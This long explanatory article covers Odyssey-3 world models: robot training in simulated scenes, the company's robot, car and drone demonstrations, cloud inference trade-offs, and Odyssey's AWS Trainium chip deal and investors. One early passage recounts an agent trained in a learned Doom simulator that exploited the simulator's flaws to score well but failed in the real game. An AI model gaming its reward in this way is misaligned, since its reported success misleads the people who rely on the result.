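Suppose a robot has to learn to put a cup on a shelf. The world model generates a picture of the kitchen, the policy picks a movement, and the world model generates the next picture. When the rollout ends, a program gives the policy a reward, perhaps 1 if the cup is standing on the shelf and 0 if it isn't. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase

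average of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ) over many rollouts

where each *r* is the reward at one step. Broken cups cost nothing here, and thousands of copies can practise at once. The trainer can also add rare hazards on purpose. 杨 writes that users of the Odyssey-3 preview can trigger events in a scene and watch how the model responds, which is the kind of control a trainer would need.

The policy is rewarded for whatever works in the simulator, so it can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in the 2018 paper that gave world models their name. They trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the game *Doom*, where the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but these didn't work in the real game. Making the simulator's predictions more random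 helped, because the agent could no longer rely on any one flaw.

| Randomness of the simulator | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.10) | 2,086 | 193 |
| High (1.15) | 918 | 1,092 |
| No training, random moves | – | 210 |

With the low setting, the agent did very well in the simulator where it practiced but slightly worse than chance in the actual game. A modern video model is far more accurate than that small simulator, but an agent trained in one could fail the same way wherever the model's physics is wrong. A robot might learn to push a cup through the edge of a shelf because that sometimes works in the model.

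Popa lists generating environments for training AI agents among six areas in which Odyssey demonstrated Odyssey-3, but gives no result for an agent trained in one of these environments and then used outside it. Cameron told *Decoder* that a world model could become the "ultimate RL [reinforcement learning] environment" for language models.

### Adapting the model to produce actions

The other route builds on the fact that a good video model has already learned a lot about how tasks are done. Its training videos show people putting thousands of cups on shelves. The model still has to learn which motor commands would make a particular robot do the same.

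The problem therefore splits into two parts:

*p*(future frames, actions | frames so far, instruction) = *p*(future frames | frames so far, instruction) × *p*(actions | frames so far, future frames)

The first factor describes how the scene will look if someone carries out the instruction, and a model can learn most of that from ordinary video. The second converts the predicted frames into commands. For example, if the gripper should be two centimetres further left in the next frame, it determines which joints have to turn and how far. This conversion is different for every machine, but it is a narrow task, so a modest number of recordings from the machine may be enough to learn it.

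This split is exact only if the pictures contain everything the commands depend on. They don't show how hard to squeeze a wet cup, so that information has to come from the robot's own recordings.

Other laboratories are following the same plan. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a robot model with 14 billion parameters, the same size as Odyssey-3. It starts from the public video model Wan and predicts future frames and actions together, so that the two match. Nvidia also adapts its Cosmos 3 models, and its *Beyond VLAs* describes a 16-billion-parameter version for one robot arm and gripper. The general Cosmos 3 training data included hundreds of millions of videos but only 8 million action samples, which indicates how much scarcer action data is.

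The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes a model that has learned to connect pictures with text and adds an output for the robot's movements. Such a model may have learned that a cup belongs on a shelf but not how a cup tips. In *From Video to Action* (2026), the robot maker 1X says that VLAs therefore need tens of thousands of hours of robot data for tasks that people find simple. 1X was introducing its own world model, so it had reason to stress this weakness.

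### What Odyssey showed

Odyssey used the second route for its four kinds of machine. 송 reports that the company gave the model a few examples for each one, showing where its cameras point and how it can move. The data and results below come from the company, as reported by Popa.

| Demonstration | Route | Data for the task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | Adapted model | Tens of hours of demonstrations | Completed tasks and recovered from errors |
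| Flexion's humanoids | Policies built on the model | Not given | Coped with changes in lighting |
| Car in India | Driving policy built on the model | About 20 hours | Drove on real roads |
| Indoor drones | Adapted model | Not given | Guided the drones |
| *Grand Theft Auto V* | Not described | Not given | Played the game |
| Environments for agents | Simulated world | Not given | Generated the environments |

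Odyssey calls this small number of examples "few-shot", which may be misleading because, with language models, the term usually means putting a handful of examples in the prompt without further training. Thirty hours of half-minute demonstrations would be 3,600 examples. That is still very little by the standards of robotics, and Cameron wants to reduce it to one example and eventually none, so that the model could work out how to operate an unfamiliar machine by itself.

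#### Robot arms

The most interesting result with the arms is that they recovered from mistakes that weren't in the demonstrations, such as a missed grasp. People rarely make mistakes when demonstrating a task, so a policy that copies them has few examples of how to recover, and one mistake makes the next more likely, as with drift.

Take a task of 100 steps with a 1% chance of going wrong at each. A policy that recovers at once will spend about one step in a bad situation. A policy that never recovers will spend 37 on average:

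100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

So recovery matters a great deal, and one would hope to gain it from a model that has watched people drop things and pick them up again. But a missed grasp is the easiest kind of error to recover from, and a knocked-over glass would be a harder test. After a missed grasp, the gripper is open, the object is still on the table, and the scene looks much as it did a few seconds earlier, so a policy that doesn't understand cause and effect might simply try again.

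#### Flexion's humanoids

Flexion, which works on humanoid robots, is the only outside user named in Popa's account. It built its own control policies on Odyssey-3, and Odyssey says those policies handled lighting changes that made the "tested baselines" fail.

A robot policy trained only under one laboratory's lamps may mistake a shadow for an object or fail to detect a white cup in sunlight. Internet video includes many kinds of lighting, so a model pretrained on it should do better. Popa's report doesn't identify the baselines, so it's unclear how much the comparison proves. If they were trained only on robot footage, the result shows that pretraining on video helps, but DreamZero and Cosmos 3 also use video pretraining. To show that Odyssey-3 is better than its rivals, Flexion would have to build the same policy on one of those models and repeat the test with the same lighting changes.

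#### The car in India

Odyssey trained the driving policy on about 20 hours of data and then used it to drive a car on real roads in India. Animals, handcarts and motorcycles often share the lanes there, making traffic less orderly than in California, where many self-driving companies trained their systems. This made India a sensible place to test whether the policy generalizes.

Twenty hours is very little data. Cameron says conventional self-driving systems can fail in unfamiliar situations even after training on hundreds of thousands of hours, at least 5,000 times as much. Popa refers only to "about 20 hours of data", so it is unclear whether a person drove those hours or Odyssey generated them. If a person drove them, they would cover roughly 600 km at an average of 30 km/h and contain very few emergencies, so the policy would have to learn nearly everything about emergencies from the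 world model. If Odyssey generated them, the car would be an example of the first route, and the result would be stronger evidence that Odyssey's simulated roads resemble real ones. Recorded driving seems more likely, given the adaptation method 송 describes.

Driving on a road is much easier than driving on it safely. Self-driving companies normally measure how far a car goes before a person has to take over. Popa's report doesn't include that distance for the Indian car, or its speed, the length of the trips or whether a safety driver was at the wheel.

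#### Drones and a video game

A drone flying indoors mainly has to avoid objects, not judge how hard to press on them, so it hardly matters that video doesn't record force. Most small drones also have electronics that keep them level without an AI model. That leaves the model to handle navigation, which suits a system that predicts how the view will change.

Outsiders could check the *Grand Theft Auto V* demonstration most easily, because anyone can buy the game, start from the same saved position and count how often the player finishes a mission or crashes. That makes it a good demonstration for Odyssey to publish a score on.

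### The lamp

In December, Cameron told *Decoder* about a newer internal demonstration in which somebody instructed a pair of robot arms to turn on a lamp that wasn't plugged in. According to Cameron, the model inferred that the lamp had to be plugged in. One gripper couldn't turn the plug the right way round, so it passed the plug to the other arm, which did, and the arms finished the job. Cameron says nobody had given explicit instructions for this and that the behaviour emerged from training.

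This is more impressive than the missed grasp, if it happened as described. The arms had to do something that wasn't in the instruction, and then change their approach when it failed. Both are consistent with the model predicting how a successful attempt would look and steering towards it. Internet video shows plenty of people plugging in lamps and passing things from one hand to the other.

How far the model went beyond its examples depends on whether the robot demonstrations included handing objects from arm to arm, which 송's account of the interview doesn't make clear. If they did, the model only had to use a familiar move at the right time. If they didn't, it carried the idea over from video of people, which would be strong evidence for Odyssey's whole approach.

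Cameron estimated that the computing cost about 20 cents. A person paid $20 an hour who took ten seconds to plug in a lamp and switch it on would cost about 6 cents, so the robot's computing costs more than three times as much, not counting the price of the arms. Cameron expects the cost to fall as Odyssey gets better at running the model. That is likely, since the costs of running other kinds of AI model have fallen quickly, though Odyssey also expects to make its models considerably larger.

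Cameron compares a world model to muscle memory, which lets people drive without thinking about their hands, and a language model to deliberate reasoning. His bolder forecast is that world models will get their own equivalent of reasoning within six months, by about June 2027. The lamp shows what such reasoning might be good for, but one success is not much evidence that it is near.

### How many successes would be enough?

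Neither the launch coverage nor Cameron's account of the lamp gives a success rate or a number of attempts, and no outside group has reported repeating any of the tests. A company can choose to show only the attempts that worked. Even if it shows every attempt, a few successes are consistent with a very wide range of success rates.

If a robot succeeds with probability *p* each time, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with an unbroken run:

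| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Turning on one lamp therefore rules out very little. Long tasks are less reliable because every step has to work. If turning on the lamp takes five steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the task succeeds only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time, which would still leave a factory with one failure in every twenty attempts.

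The licences deserve more attention than the videos because customers can run such tests themselves. Odyssey says it licensed the model to more than ten leading "physical AI" companies (makers of robots, vehicles and the like) in the two months before re:Invent. That is quick for a new model. But a licence could be anything from a paid contract for a fleet of robots to a few months' trial, and 송's report doesn't include the companies' names or what they pay. The number of licences shows that robot makers are curious about Odyssey-3, and if they renew in 2027, that would be evidence that it works for them.

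### Should a robot's model run in the cloud?

The licensees will also have to decide where the model runs. Cameron favours the cloud, with the robot sending its camera images to a data centre and receiving movement commands back, over a satellite network such as Starlink if necessary. He doubts that world models with public weights, running on the machine itself, will become the norm. He says a system confined to local hardware is always at a disadvantage. Factories need speed and reliability but can use Ethernet or Wi-Fi, and a robot at home can move slowly.

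A rough calculation supports him on the hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes. That fits in the 128 gigabytes of memory on Jetson Thor, a computer Nvidia sells for robots. But the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each pass, and Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so a pass takes at least a tenth of a second. A B200 in a data centre can read the same amount in about 3.5 milliseconds.

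The gap matters more if the machine runs several plans through the world model to compare them before it moves. Ten plans of two seconds each, at 20 frames a second, require 400 frames for a single decision. No computer that fits in a robot could generate those frames quickly with a model of this size, and a larger model would widen the gap.

The drawbacks are the delay, the risk of losing the connection, and what the machine does when that happens. The table is based on an assumed reply time of 150 milliseconds, including network and model computing time, and an assumed two-second dropout when the connection is bad.

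| Machine | Speed | Distance moved in 150 ms | Distance moved in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at home | 0.2 m/s | 3 cm | 40 cm |
| Indoor drone | 2 m/s | 30 cm | 4 m |
| Car in town | 50 km/h | 2.1 m | 28 m |
| Car on a motorway | 110 km/h | 4.6 m | 61 m |

Delay alone is a weaker objection than it may seem, because human drivers often need about a second to react to something unexpected. A car that always reacted in 150 milliseconds would compare well with them. The model can also send a second of movement commands at a time, so the machine keeps moving smoothly while it waits for the next batch, but it is then acting on an old image.

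A humanoid has to correct its balance hundreds of times a second, so that part of its control must run on board even if the rest runs remotely. Cameron compares a world model to muscle memory. If that is right, the model does the kind of work that people do fastest, which a slow connection would disrupt most, so a world model would be harder to run remotely than deliberate reasoning.

Lost connections are the stronger objection, because a connection that is fast on average can still leave a car without control for 28 metres. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a drone has to hover or land, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident. Drones and cars therefore need a second system on board that can reach safety alone, and building one for a car involves most of the difficulty of driving.

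Relying on the cloud also means many machines could fail at once. Waymo's cars drive with their own computers but sometimes send requests for confirmation to remote staff. Waymo said that when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, a surge in requests delayed replies, which added to the congestion. Those cars needed help only occasionally, so a fleet that depended on a data centre for every movement would be in much more trouble. A household robot would also raise privacy concerns, because it would have to send video from inside the home to somebody else's servers all day.

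Cameron's position also suits his business. A company that runs its model in the cloud can charge for each task and keep the weights secret, while a robot maker with a good public model could stop paying. Nvidia, which sells chips for both the cloud and robots, is less committed to either. It offers Cosmos 3 in sizes from 4 billion to 64 billion parameters and calls the smallest Edge, the industry's term for computing on or near the machine.

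Odyssey may end up there as well. Cameron said on *Decoder* that each large model helps train the next generation of small ones. If a small model can learn most of what the large one has learned about plugs and lamps, it could run on the robot and use the cloud only for hard problems. That arrangement would work for cars and humanoids, which can't depend on a connection. Cameron's version is already plausible for a factory arm that has a wired network connection and is bolted to the floor, so it can't fall.

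## Why did Odyssey choose AWS and its Trainium chips?

Odyssey runs its models in data centres and wants robots to use them remotely, so it has to rent a great deal of computing power. On 17 June 2026, the day it announced its funding, Odyssey made Amazon Web Services (AWS) its "preferred cloud provider". AWS rents out Nvidia's chips and Trainium, a chip Amazon designs itself.

### What the companies agreed

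Odyssey said in its release that it would use Trainium "in addition to other chips" and work with AWS on research and on selling the results to customers. InvestGame reports that Odyssey's technical partner is Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium. Neither company has published how long the agreement lasts, how much Odyssey has promised to spend or whether it gets a discount.

Nothing in the release stops Odyssey from using other chips or other cloud companies, though some coverage makes its choice look like an exclusive switch away from Nvidia. In June, for example, Amazon wrote that start-ups building world models were choosing Trainium "over other chips". Even if Odyssey moved all its work to AWS, it could keep using Nvidia's chips. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the head of AWS, Matt Garman, as saying that AWS has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia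 chips and plans to add 2 million more over two years.

Until the deal, Odyssey had publicly mentioned using only Nvidia's chips. Odyssey-1 ran on H100s in the United States and Europe. The company trained Odyssey-2 Max on several hundred B200s, which are two years newer. In June, Cameron said Odyssey's tools ran on B200s and H200s (H100s with more memory), according to The Irish Times.

### Why one user can occupy a whole chip

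A chatbot user spends most of the time reading and typing, and the chip can serve other people during that time. A world model has to keep producing frames even if the user does nothing, one every 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second. It can't generate frames ahead of the user's input, and a late frame freezes the picture.

AWS's *World Models and the multimodal AI stack* points out that 50 users of a text model can share a chip, whereas users of a live video model can't. A short calculation shows why. For each pass through a model, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

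time ≥ the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this a roofline estimate. Cameron says Odyssey made them from the start of its work on Max, to make sure the finished model would run live on the intended chips.

Odyssey-3 has 14 billion parameters. Suppose each takes up one byte, a latent covers four frames, and each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Some public video models work this way, but Odyssey hasn't published these details. A latent for the standard version's 832 by 480 picture would then have 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens.

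AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* gives a peak speed of 362 petaflops for 144 Trainium3 chips, or about 2.5 petaflops each. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) Each chip reads 4.9 terabytes a second from memory. Every parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one pass takes at least:

- reading: 14 × 10⁹ / (4.9 × 10¹²) = 2.9 milliseconds
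- arithmetic: 2 × 14 × 10⁹ × 1,560 / (2.51 × 10¹⁵) = 17.4 milliseconds

Arithmetic is the limit here, by a factor of six.

For a language model of the same size that writes one token at a time for one user, reading the parameters still takes 2.9 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only a hundredth of a millisecond. The chip can therefore use the same parameters for other people's tokens in almost no extra time, up to about 257 tokens, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In practice the limit is lower, because the chip also has to read each user's conversation. A single user of the world model already requires 1,560 tokens, so a second user would double the time.

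The table extends the illustration to Odyssey-3 Pro, which has a larger picture, and is based on an assumed four denoising passes per latent. The deadline is 200 milliseconds, the length of four frames at 20 frames a second.

| Minimum time on one Trainium3 | Standard, 832 × 480 | Pro, 1280 × 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per latent | 1,560 | 3,600 |
| Reading, one pass | 2.9 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Arithmetic, one pass | 17.4 ms | 40.1 ms |
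| Four passes at peak speed | 70 ms | 160 ms |
| Four passes at half of peak speed | 139 ms | 321 ms |

No chip runs at its peak speed all the time. At half of peak speed, the standard version needs most of a chip for each user, and Pro needs more than one. Some models need 50 passes before distillation. With that many, even the standard version would take 870 milliseconds at peak speed.

The estimate leaves out the decoder, the network connection and the work of attending to earlier frames. In a model laid out like the one in the earlier cache example, attending to all of the last four seconds or so would roughly double both the data read and the arithmetic. Arithmetic would still be the limit, but each user would need about twice as much computing power.

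### What an hour of simulation costs

The same AWS article says, without giving a source, that Odyssey needs a dedicated H100 for each session, at $50 an hour. Its two writers are a venture investor and a member of AWS's start-up team, and neither works at Odyssey.

Cameron's own figures are far lower. When Odyssey-1 came out in May 2025, he put the cost at $1 to $2 per user-hour. The Irish Times reported that it was $2 to $4 in June 2026, not counting the cost of training the model.

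Rental prices also make $50 look wrong. In 2025, specialist cloud companies typically charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an H100. That June, AWS cut its list price to about $55 an hour for a machine with eight of them, or about $7 per chip. The writers may have mistaken the price of a whole machine for the price of one chip. They are probably right that each session uses about one chip, because Cameron's $2 to $4 is close to the rental price of one chip.

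Cameron wrote in 2025 that the cost was "decreasing fast", but a year later it had doubled, probably because Odyssey's models grew faster than its efficiency improved.

At $2 to $4 an hour, a person who played for an hour a day would cost Odyssey $60 to $120 a month, several times the price of a typical AI subscription. That is a serious problem for games and education. A robotics company could easily afford the price for one engineer trying out a scene, but training a policy can involve thousands of simulations at once. Running 1,000 of them for a day would cost $48,000 to $96,000.

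### How Trainium3 differs from an Nvidia chip

An Nvidia chip runs many small groups of calculations and decides from moment to moment which of them to run next. If one group is waiting for data from memory, the chip switches to another. Trainium relies more on planning. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* explains that the units in each Trainium3 core share 32 megabytes of fast local memory, and that a compiler coordinates their work. (A compiler is a program that translates the developer's code into instructions for the chip.)

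This arrangement should suit a world model. Each latent has the same number of tokens and needs the same number of passes, so the compiler can plan the work once and the chip can repeat it. Chatbot requests vary much more in length. But Amazon didn't design Trainium around world models. Ron Diamant, the chip's chief architect, told Amazon's website that the team studies many kinds of AI and builds a general set of instructions for the basic operations they share.

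Diamant also says that Trainium, unlike many competing chips, can run at 80% of its peak speed for long periods without overheating. Any long training run would benefit from that. According to Amazon's article, world models need it more because developers can train language models "in bursts". This is doubtful, since training a large language model also keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months.

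### The results from June and December 2026

Amazon reported in June that Odyssey had reached 80% "model flop utilization" on Trainium3:

utilisation = useful operations per second / peak operations per second

Utilisation compares a chip only with its own maximum speed, so it can't show which chip provides more useful computing for each dollar. Amazon nevertheless concludes that Odyssey gets nearly twice as much as most companies, which it says consider 40 to 50% utilisation good. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 4.5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so at 45% utilisation it delivers about 2.0 petaflops, the same as a Trainium3 at 80%. Trainium3 would save money in this case only if it cost less to rent.

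Odyssey and AWS presented newer results at the re:Invent conference in December. 송 reports that Odyssey trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, that utilisation rose above 85% in the most computationally intensive part of the work, and that performance per dollar improved 3.5-fold.

The 85% isn't necessarily better than June's 80%, because it covers only the heaviest part. Suppose that part takes up 80% of the training time, and that utilisation in the rest, such as exchanging data between chips, is 20%. The average is then only 72%:

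0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20% = 72%

The 3.5-fold improvement would be the most important result for customers and investors, but 송's report doesn't give the baseline. The table shows what each of three possible baselines would require, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 85% utilisation on Trainium3 and 45% on Nvidia's chips.

| Possible baseline | What a 3.5-fold improvement would require |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Trainium3 costs about 30% as much to rent |
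| Nvidia H100 | Trainium3 costs about 70% as much to rent |
| Odyssey's first, untuned version on Trainium3 | Utilisation started at about 24% |

A 70% discount against the B200 would be very large, and it would have to be even larger if Odyssey trained in 16-bit arithmetic, as many developers do. Trainium3 has a 16-bit peak of about 0.7 petaflops, against 2.2 for a B200, so the chip would have to cost only a sixth as much.

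The untuned version is the most natural baseline. 송 mentions the two numbers together as things the companies had improved, and 24% utilisation would be quite normal for a first attempt on an unfamiliar chip. If this is right, the 3.5 figure reflects the skill of Odyssey's engineers and doesn't show that Trainium3 is cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

#### An outside test

The best outside evidence on price comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on Trainium3 and its competitors. They divided each chip's performance by its total cost of ownership, which includes the purchase price and expenses such as electricity. By this measure, Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 and every other chip except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Amazon's engineers, including Diamant, helped check the experiments.

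This is good evidence that Trainium3 is cheap for running language models, but it may not apply to world models. An agent that writes code generates text token by token, and its speed is usually limited by how fast the chip reads from memory. Odyssey's model depends more on arithmetic, and Trainium3's peak arithmetic speed is little more than half that of a B200. The cost of owning the chips also matters more to Amazon than to Odyssey, which pays the rent the two companies agreed on.

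### Moving the software

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch, a free toolkit. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which thousands of engineers have refined over nearly twenty years. Odyssey had to make its models work without CUDA.

AWS says that existing PyTorch code runs on Trainium3 without changes. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains why the older software required changes. PyTorch normally runs code line by line, so researchers can see at once where something went wrong. The older Trainium software collected many operations, compiled them together and ran them later. Researchers had to put special markers throughout their code and use unfamiliar commands to spread training over many chips.

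With Amazon's new software, engineers can in theory adapt code written for Nvidia's chips mainly by replacing the word "cuda" with "neuron", Amazon's name for its software. Chen and Patel, who are also at SemiAnalysis, tried it for a couple of weeks in the autumn of 2026. They liked it but ran into some bugs, and they judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. However, they preferred Amazon's profiler to Nvidia's. A profiler shows engineers which parts of a chip are idle, so a team trying to raise utilisation from 24% to 85% would use it constantly.

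Odyssey started before the software was this good. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* reported in December 2025 that the first version of the software let developers use the chip's cores only individually or in pairs. That suited specialists who write their own low-level code, but most researchers prefer to treat eight cores as a single large core, which AWS didn't plan to support until mid-2026. Odyssey's engineers had reached 80% by June with "minimal support" from Amazon, so some of them must know chips well. Diamant called the team "very, very impressive".

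A port by Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models, gives an idea of the work involved in moving a model to Trainium. *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026) describes getting LTX-2.5, which generates video clips with sound, to run on a borrowed Trainium3 machine in the last five days of the loan. According to oaoage's *LTX-2.5* (2026), the first working version took 5 minutes and 20 seconds to make a ten-second clip of 960 by 544 pixels. After tuning, it took 22 to 23 seconds, with four times as many pixels in each frame.

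So a small team can get a video model working on Trainium3 in days, but the first version may be more than ten times slower than it needs to be. That makes a 3.5-fold improvement from tuning alone easy to believe. The finished port still took more than twice a clip's running time to generate it. This isn't evidence that Trainium3 is too slow for live worlds, because LTX-2.5 doesn't have to react to a user and Corvoysier used only half of the machine.

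Odyssey will have to repeat some of this work if it moves its models again. Low-level code for Trainium doesn't run on Nvidia's chips, and each Trainium-only improvement makes the other chips Odyssey uses slower and more expensive by comparison.

### Will Amazon's next chips help?

At the December conference, AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip. Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that the second chip keeps its data in very fast on-chip memory, so it spends less time fetching data. Amazon's new language model, Ergo, writes 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

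Odyssey should not expect a similar gain. In the illustration above, the chip finishes reading the parameters after 2.9 milliseconds but takes 17.4 milliseconds to finish the arithmetic, so faster memory wouldn't shorten the pass.

Trainium4 should help much more. AWS plans to release it in the second half of 2027 with 10 times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). AWS raised the target from six times a year earlier, partly because AI agents ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's circuits and made an important circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

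The tenfold gain applies only to 4-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, AWS lists a fivefold gain, which would cut the pass from 17.4 to 3.5 milliseconds. Odyssey could then serve about five times as many users per chip, or serve the same number with a 70-billion-parameter model. Cameron wants much larger models, so the cost per user may not fall by much.

Memory grows more slowly, from 144 gigabytes per Trainium3 chip to 288 per Trainium4 chip. In the earlier example, a full cache for two minutes of video took about 2 terabytes, which would fill 14 Trainium3 chips or seven Trainium4 chips. AWS has developed a compression method for Trainium4 that made caches 3.54 times smaller in its tests, with almost no loss of quality. If it works equally well for video, two Trainium4 chips would be enough.

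*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 chips in 2027, instead of only renting them out through AWS. Odyssey could then run its Trainium code in data centres outside AWS. A factory that didn't want to depend on an internet connection could buy the chips and run Odyssey's model on site, if Odyssey were willing to license it that way.

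### Price, fit, supply or investment?

Price is the best-supported reason for Odyssey's choice. In its release, Odyssey says both companies expect Trainium to offer "industry-leading price performance", and running costs of $2 to $4 an hour give Odyssey a strong motive to save. Amazon can also afford to charge less because it designs Trainium itself, whereas Nvidia's customers pay what Xie and colleagues call a huge markup.

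It is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from the chips themselves and how much from the terms of the deal. The Irish Times reports that Odyssey's partnerships with chip companies will offset some of the cost of training and running its models. The chips could be cheaper for any customer, or Odyssey could be getting discounts or free computing that others wouldn't get. In the second case, Odyssey's costs would rise when those terms ended.

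Trainium clearly suits Odyssey's models well enough, since utilisation of 80% would be impossible otherwise. But nobody has published a test of the same Odyssey model on Trainium3 and on a B200, so there is no direct evidence that Trainium suits them better. Decart, which makes live video models, also trains on Trainium, and this provides some support. Amazon says Decart gets four times the performance of "conventional chips", but doesn't specify which chips those are.

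There is little sign that a shortage of Nvidia's chips also pushed Odyssey towards Trainium. The company obtained several hundred of Nvidia's B200s for Max when it had raised far less money. Trainium isn't plentiful either. Amazon's chief executive told investors in 2026 that customers had signed contracts for about $225 billion worth of it, and OpenAI alone has committed to using about 2 gigawatts of capacity. But the Chinese news site iFeng reports that AWS adds tens of thousands of AI chips in a typical week. Odyssey might get a share of them as a favoured customer, though neither company has mentioned a reserved supply.

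Amazon's investment probably influenced the decision, since Odyssey announced both together. But Odyssey also had evidence that the chips worked. It had Trainium3 running at 80% utilisation by June, which must have taken considerable engineering before or around the time it signed. Chipmakers that invest in Odyssey also don't always get a similar agreement. AMD's venture arm joined the same round, but the release includes no plan to use AMD's chips.

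## What do chip companies gain by investing in a customer?

Four companies that sell or rent out AI chips have a stake in Odyssey. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has held shares through GV since 2024, Nvidia has held a stake since February 2026, and Amazon and AMD bought theirs in June. A chip company that invests in a customer can gain both from a rise in the value of the shares and from the chips the customer buys with the money.

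Critics call this circular financing, a label that annoys the chief executives involved, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, measured how common such financing is. They counted an investment by one AI firm in another as circular if the two also traded with each other at any time from 2021 to 2025. Only 16.1% of investments between AI firms were circular, but they accounted for 46.4% of the money invested. In most of the circular investments, the investor was the supplier.

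The second percentage overstates the amount of circular funding, because Frost and colleagues counted an entire funding round if at least one of its investors traded with the company. By that method, all $310 million of Odyssey's round would count, although Natural Capital led it and Amazon may have supplied only a small part.

### Following the money

Suppose a chipmaker pays $100 million for new shares in a start-up. The start-up spends $80 million of this on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $40 million to make, and the rest on salaries. The chipmaker now has shares worth $100 million and has recorded $80 million in sales, with a profit of $40 million. But it has $60 million less in the bank than before:

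−100 + 80 − 40 = −60

In the second year, the start-up might find customers whose payments cover another $80 million order, and new investors might then pay 50% more for its shares. It might find no customers, in which case the chipmaker would have to buy another $100 million of shares to fund the second order. Or it might fail before ordering again.

| $ million, both years together | Customers fund the second order | Chipmaker funds the second order | Start-up fails |
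|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Profit on the chips | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Gain or loss on the shares | +50 | 0 | −100 |
| Total profit | 130 | 80 | −60 |
| Change in cash | −20 | −120 | −60 |

Chip sales are the same in the first two cases, so they alone can't show whether anybody wants what the start-up makes, but the cash differs. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker eventually records the full loss, but only after a year in which it reported a profit.

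The chipmaker's gain also depends on whether the start-up would have bought the chips anyway. If another investor would have put in the same $100 million, the chipmaker's money created no extra sales in the first year. Otherwise, it created the first order, and only later orders can show whether the demand lasts.

A cloud company takes less risk than a chipmaker that sells its chips outright. If Odyssey failed, AWS would still have the Trainium chips and could rent them to someone else.

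Any commitment Odyssey made to spend money on AWS is not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much of Amazon's investment will come back as cloud fees. Amazon doesn't need Odyssey to make its sales look bigger, because even if Odyssey spent its entire $310 million on Trainium, that would be about 0.14% of the $225 billion in Trainium contracts that Amazon's chief executive has reported.

### What each supplier wants from Odyssey

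Amazon probably wants a demanding customer to show to others. Trainium's largest known customers are Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly build language models. Odyssey's live video is a good way to show the chip doing other work. Amazon publicised Odyssey's 80% utilisation in June and gave the company a place at its main conference in December. Odyssey's engineers also find out where Amazon's software is slow, which helps Amazon improve it for other customers.

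AMD has less to show for its investment so far, since neither it nor Odyssey has announced that Odyssey uses AMD's chips. AMD's dealings with World Labs, another world-model company, suggest what it hoped to gain from Odyssey. In March, AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) described joint work to make World Labs' models run well on AMD's Instinct chips and to sell the results. World models are new enough that some developers haven't settled on Nvidia's chips and software, so a chipmaker that helps them early can still win their business.

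Nvidia supplied the chips on which Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max, but it also offers developers its own world model, Cosmos 3. Nvidia sells chips if Cosmos succeeds or if Odyssey succeeds on Nvidia's hardware. If Odyssey succeeds on Trainium instead, Nvidia still gains on its Odyssey shares. Nvidia has made similar arrangements elsewhere. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, notes that it also works with Wayve, Hawke's former employer, which has built world models for self-driving cars.

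Alphabet has a similar mix of interests, since Google designs its own AI chips and Google DeepMind makes the rival world model Genie 3.

### Three larger deals

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is the closest large comparison, because Anthropic also rents Amazon's computing power. *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and has agreed to buy more shares after Anthropic's stock-market listing. Baker, an economist and a critic of these deals, argues that the investment helped Anthropic pay Amazon, both directly and because the backing of such a large company persuaded other investors to contribute.

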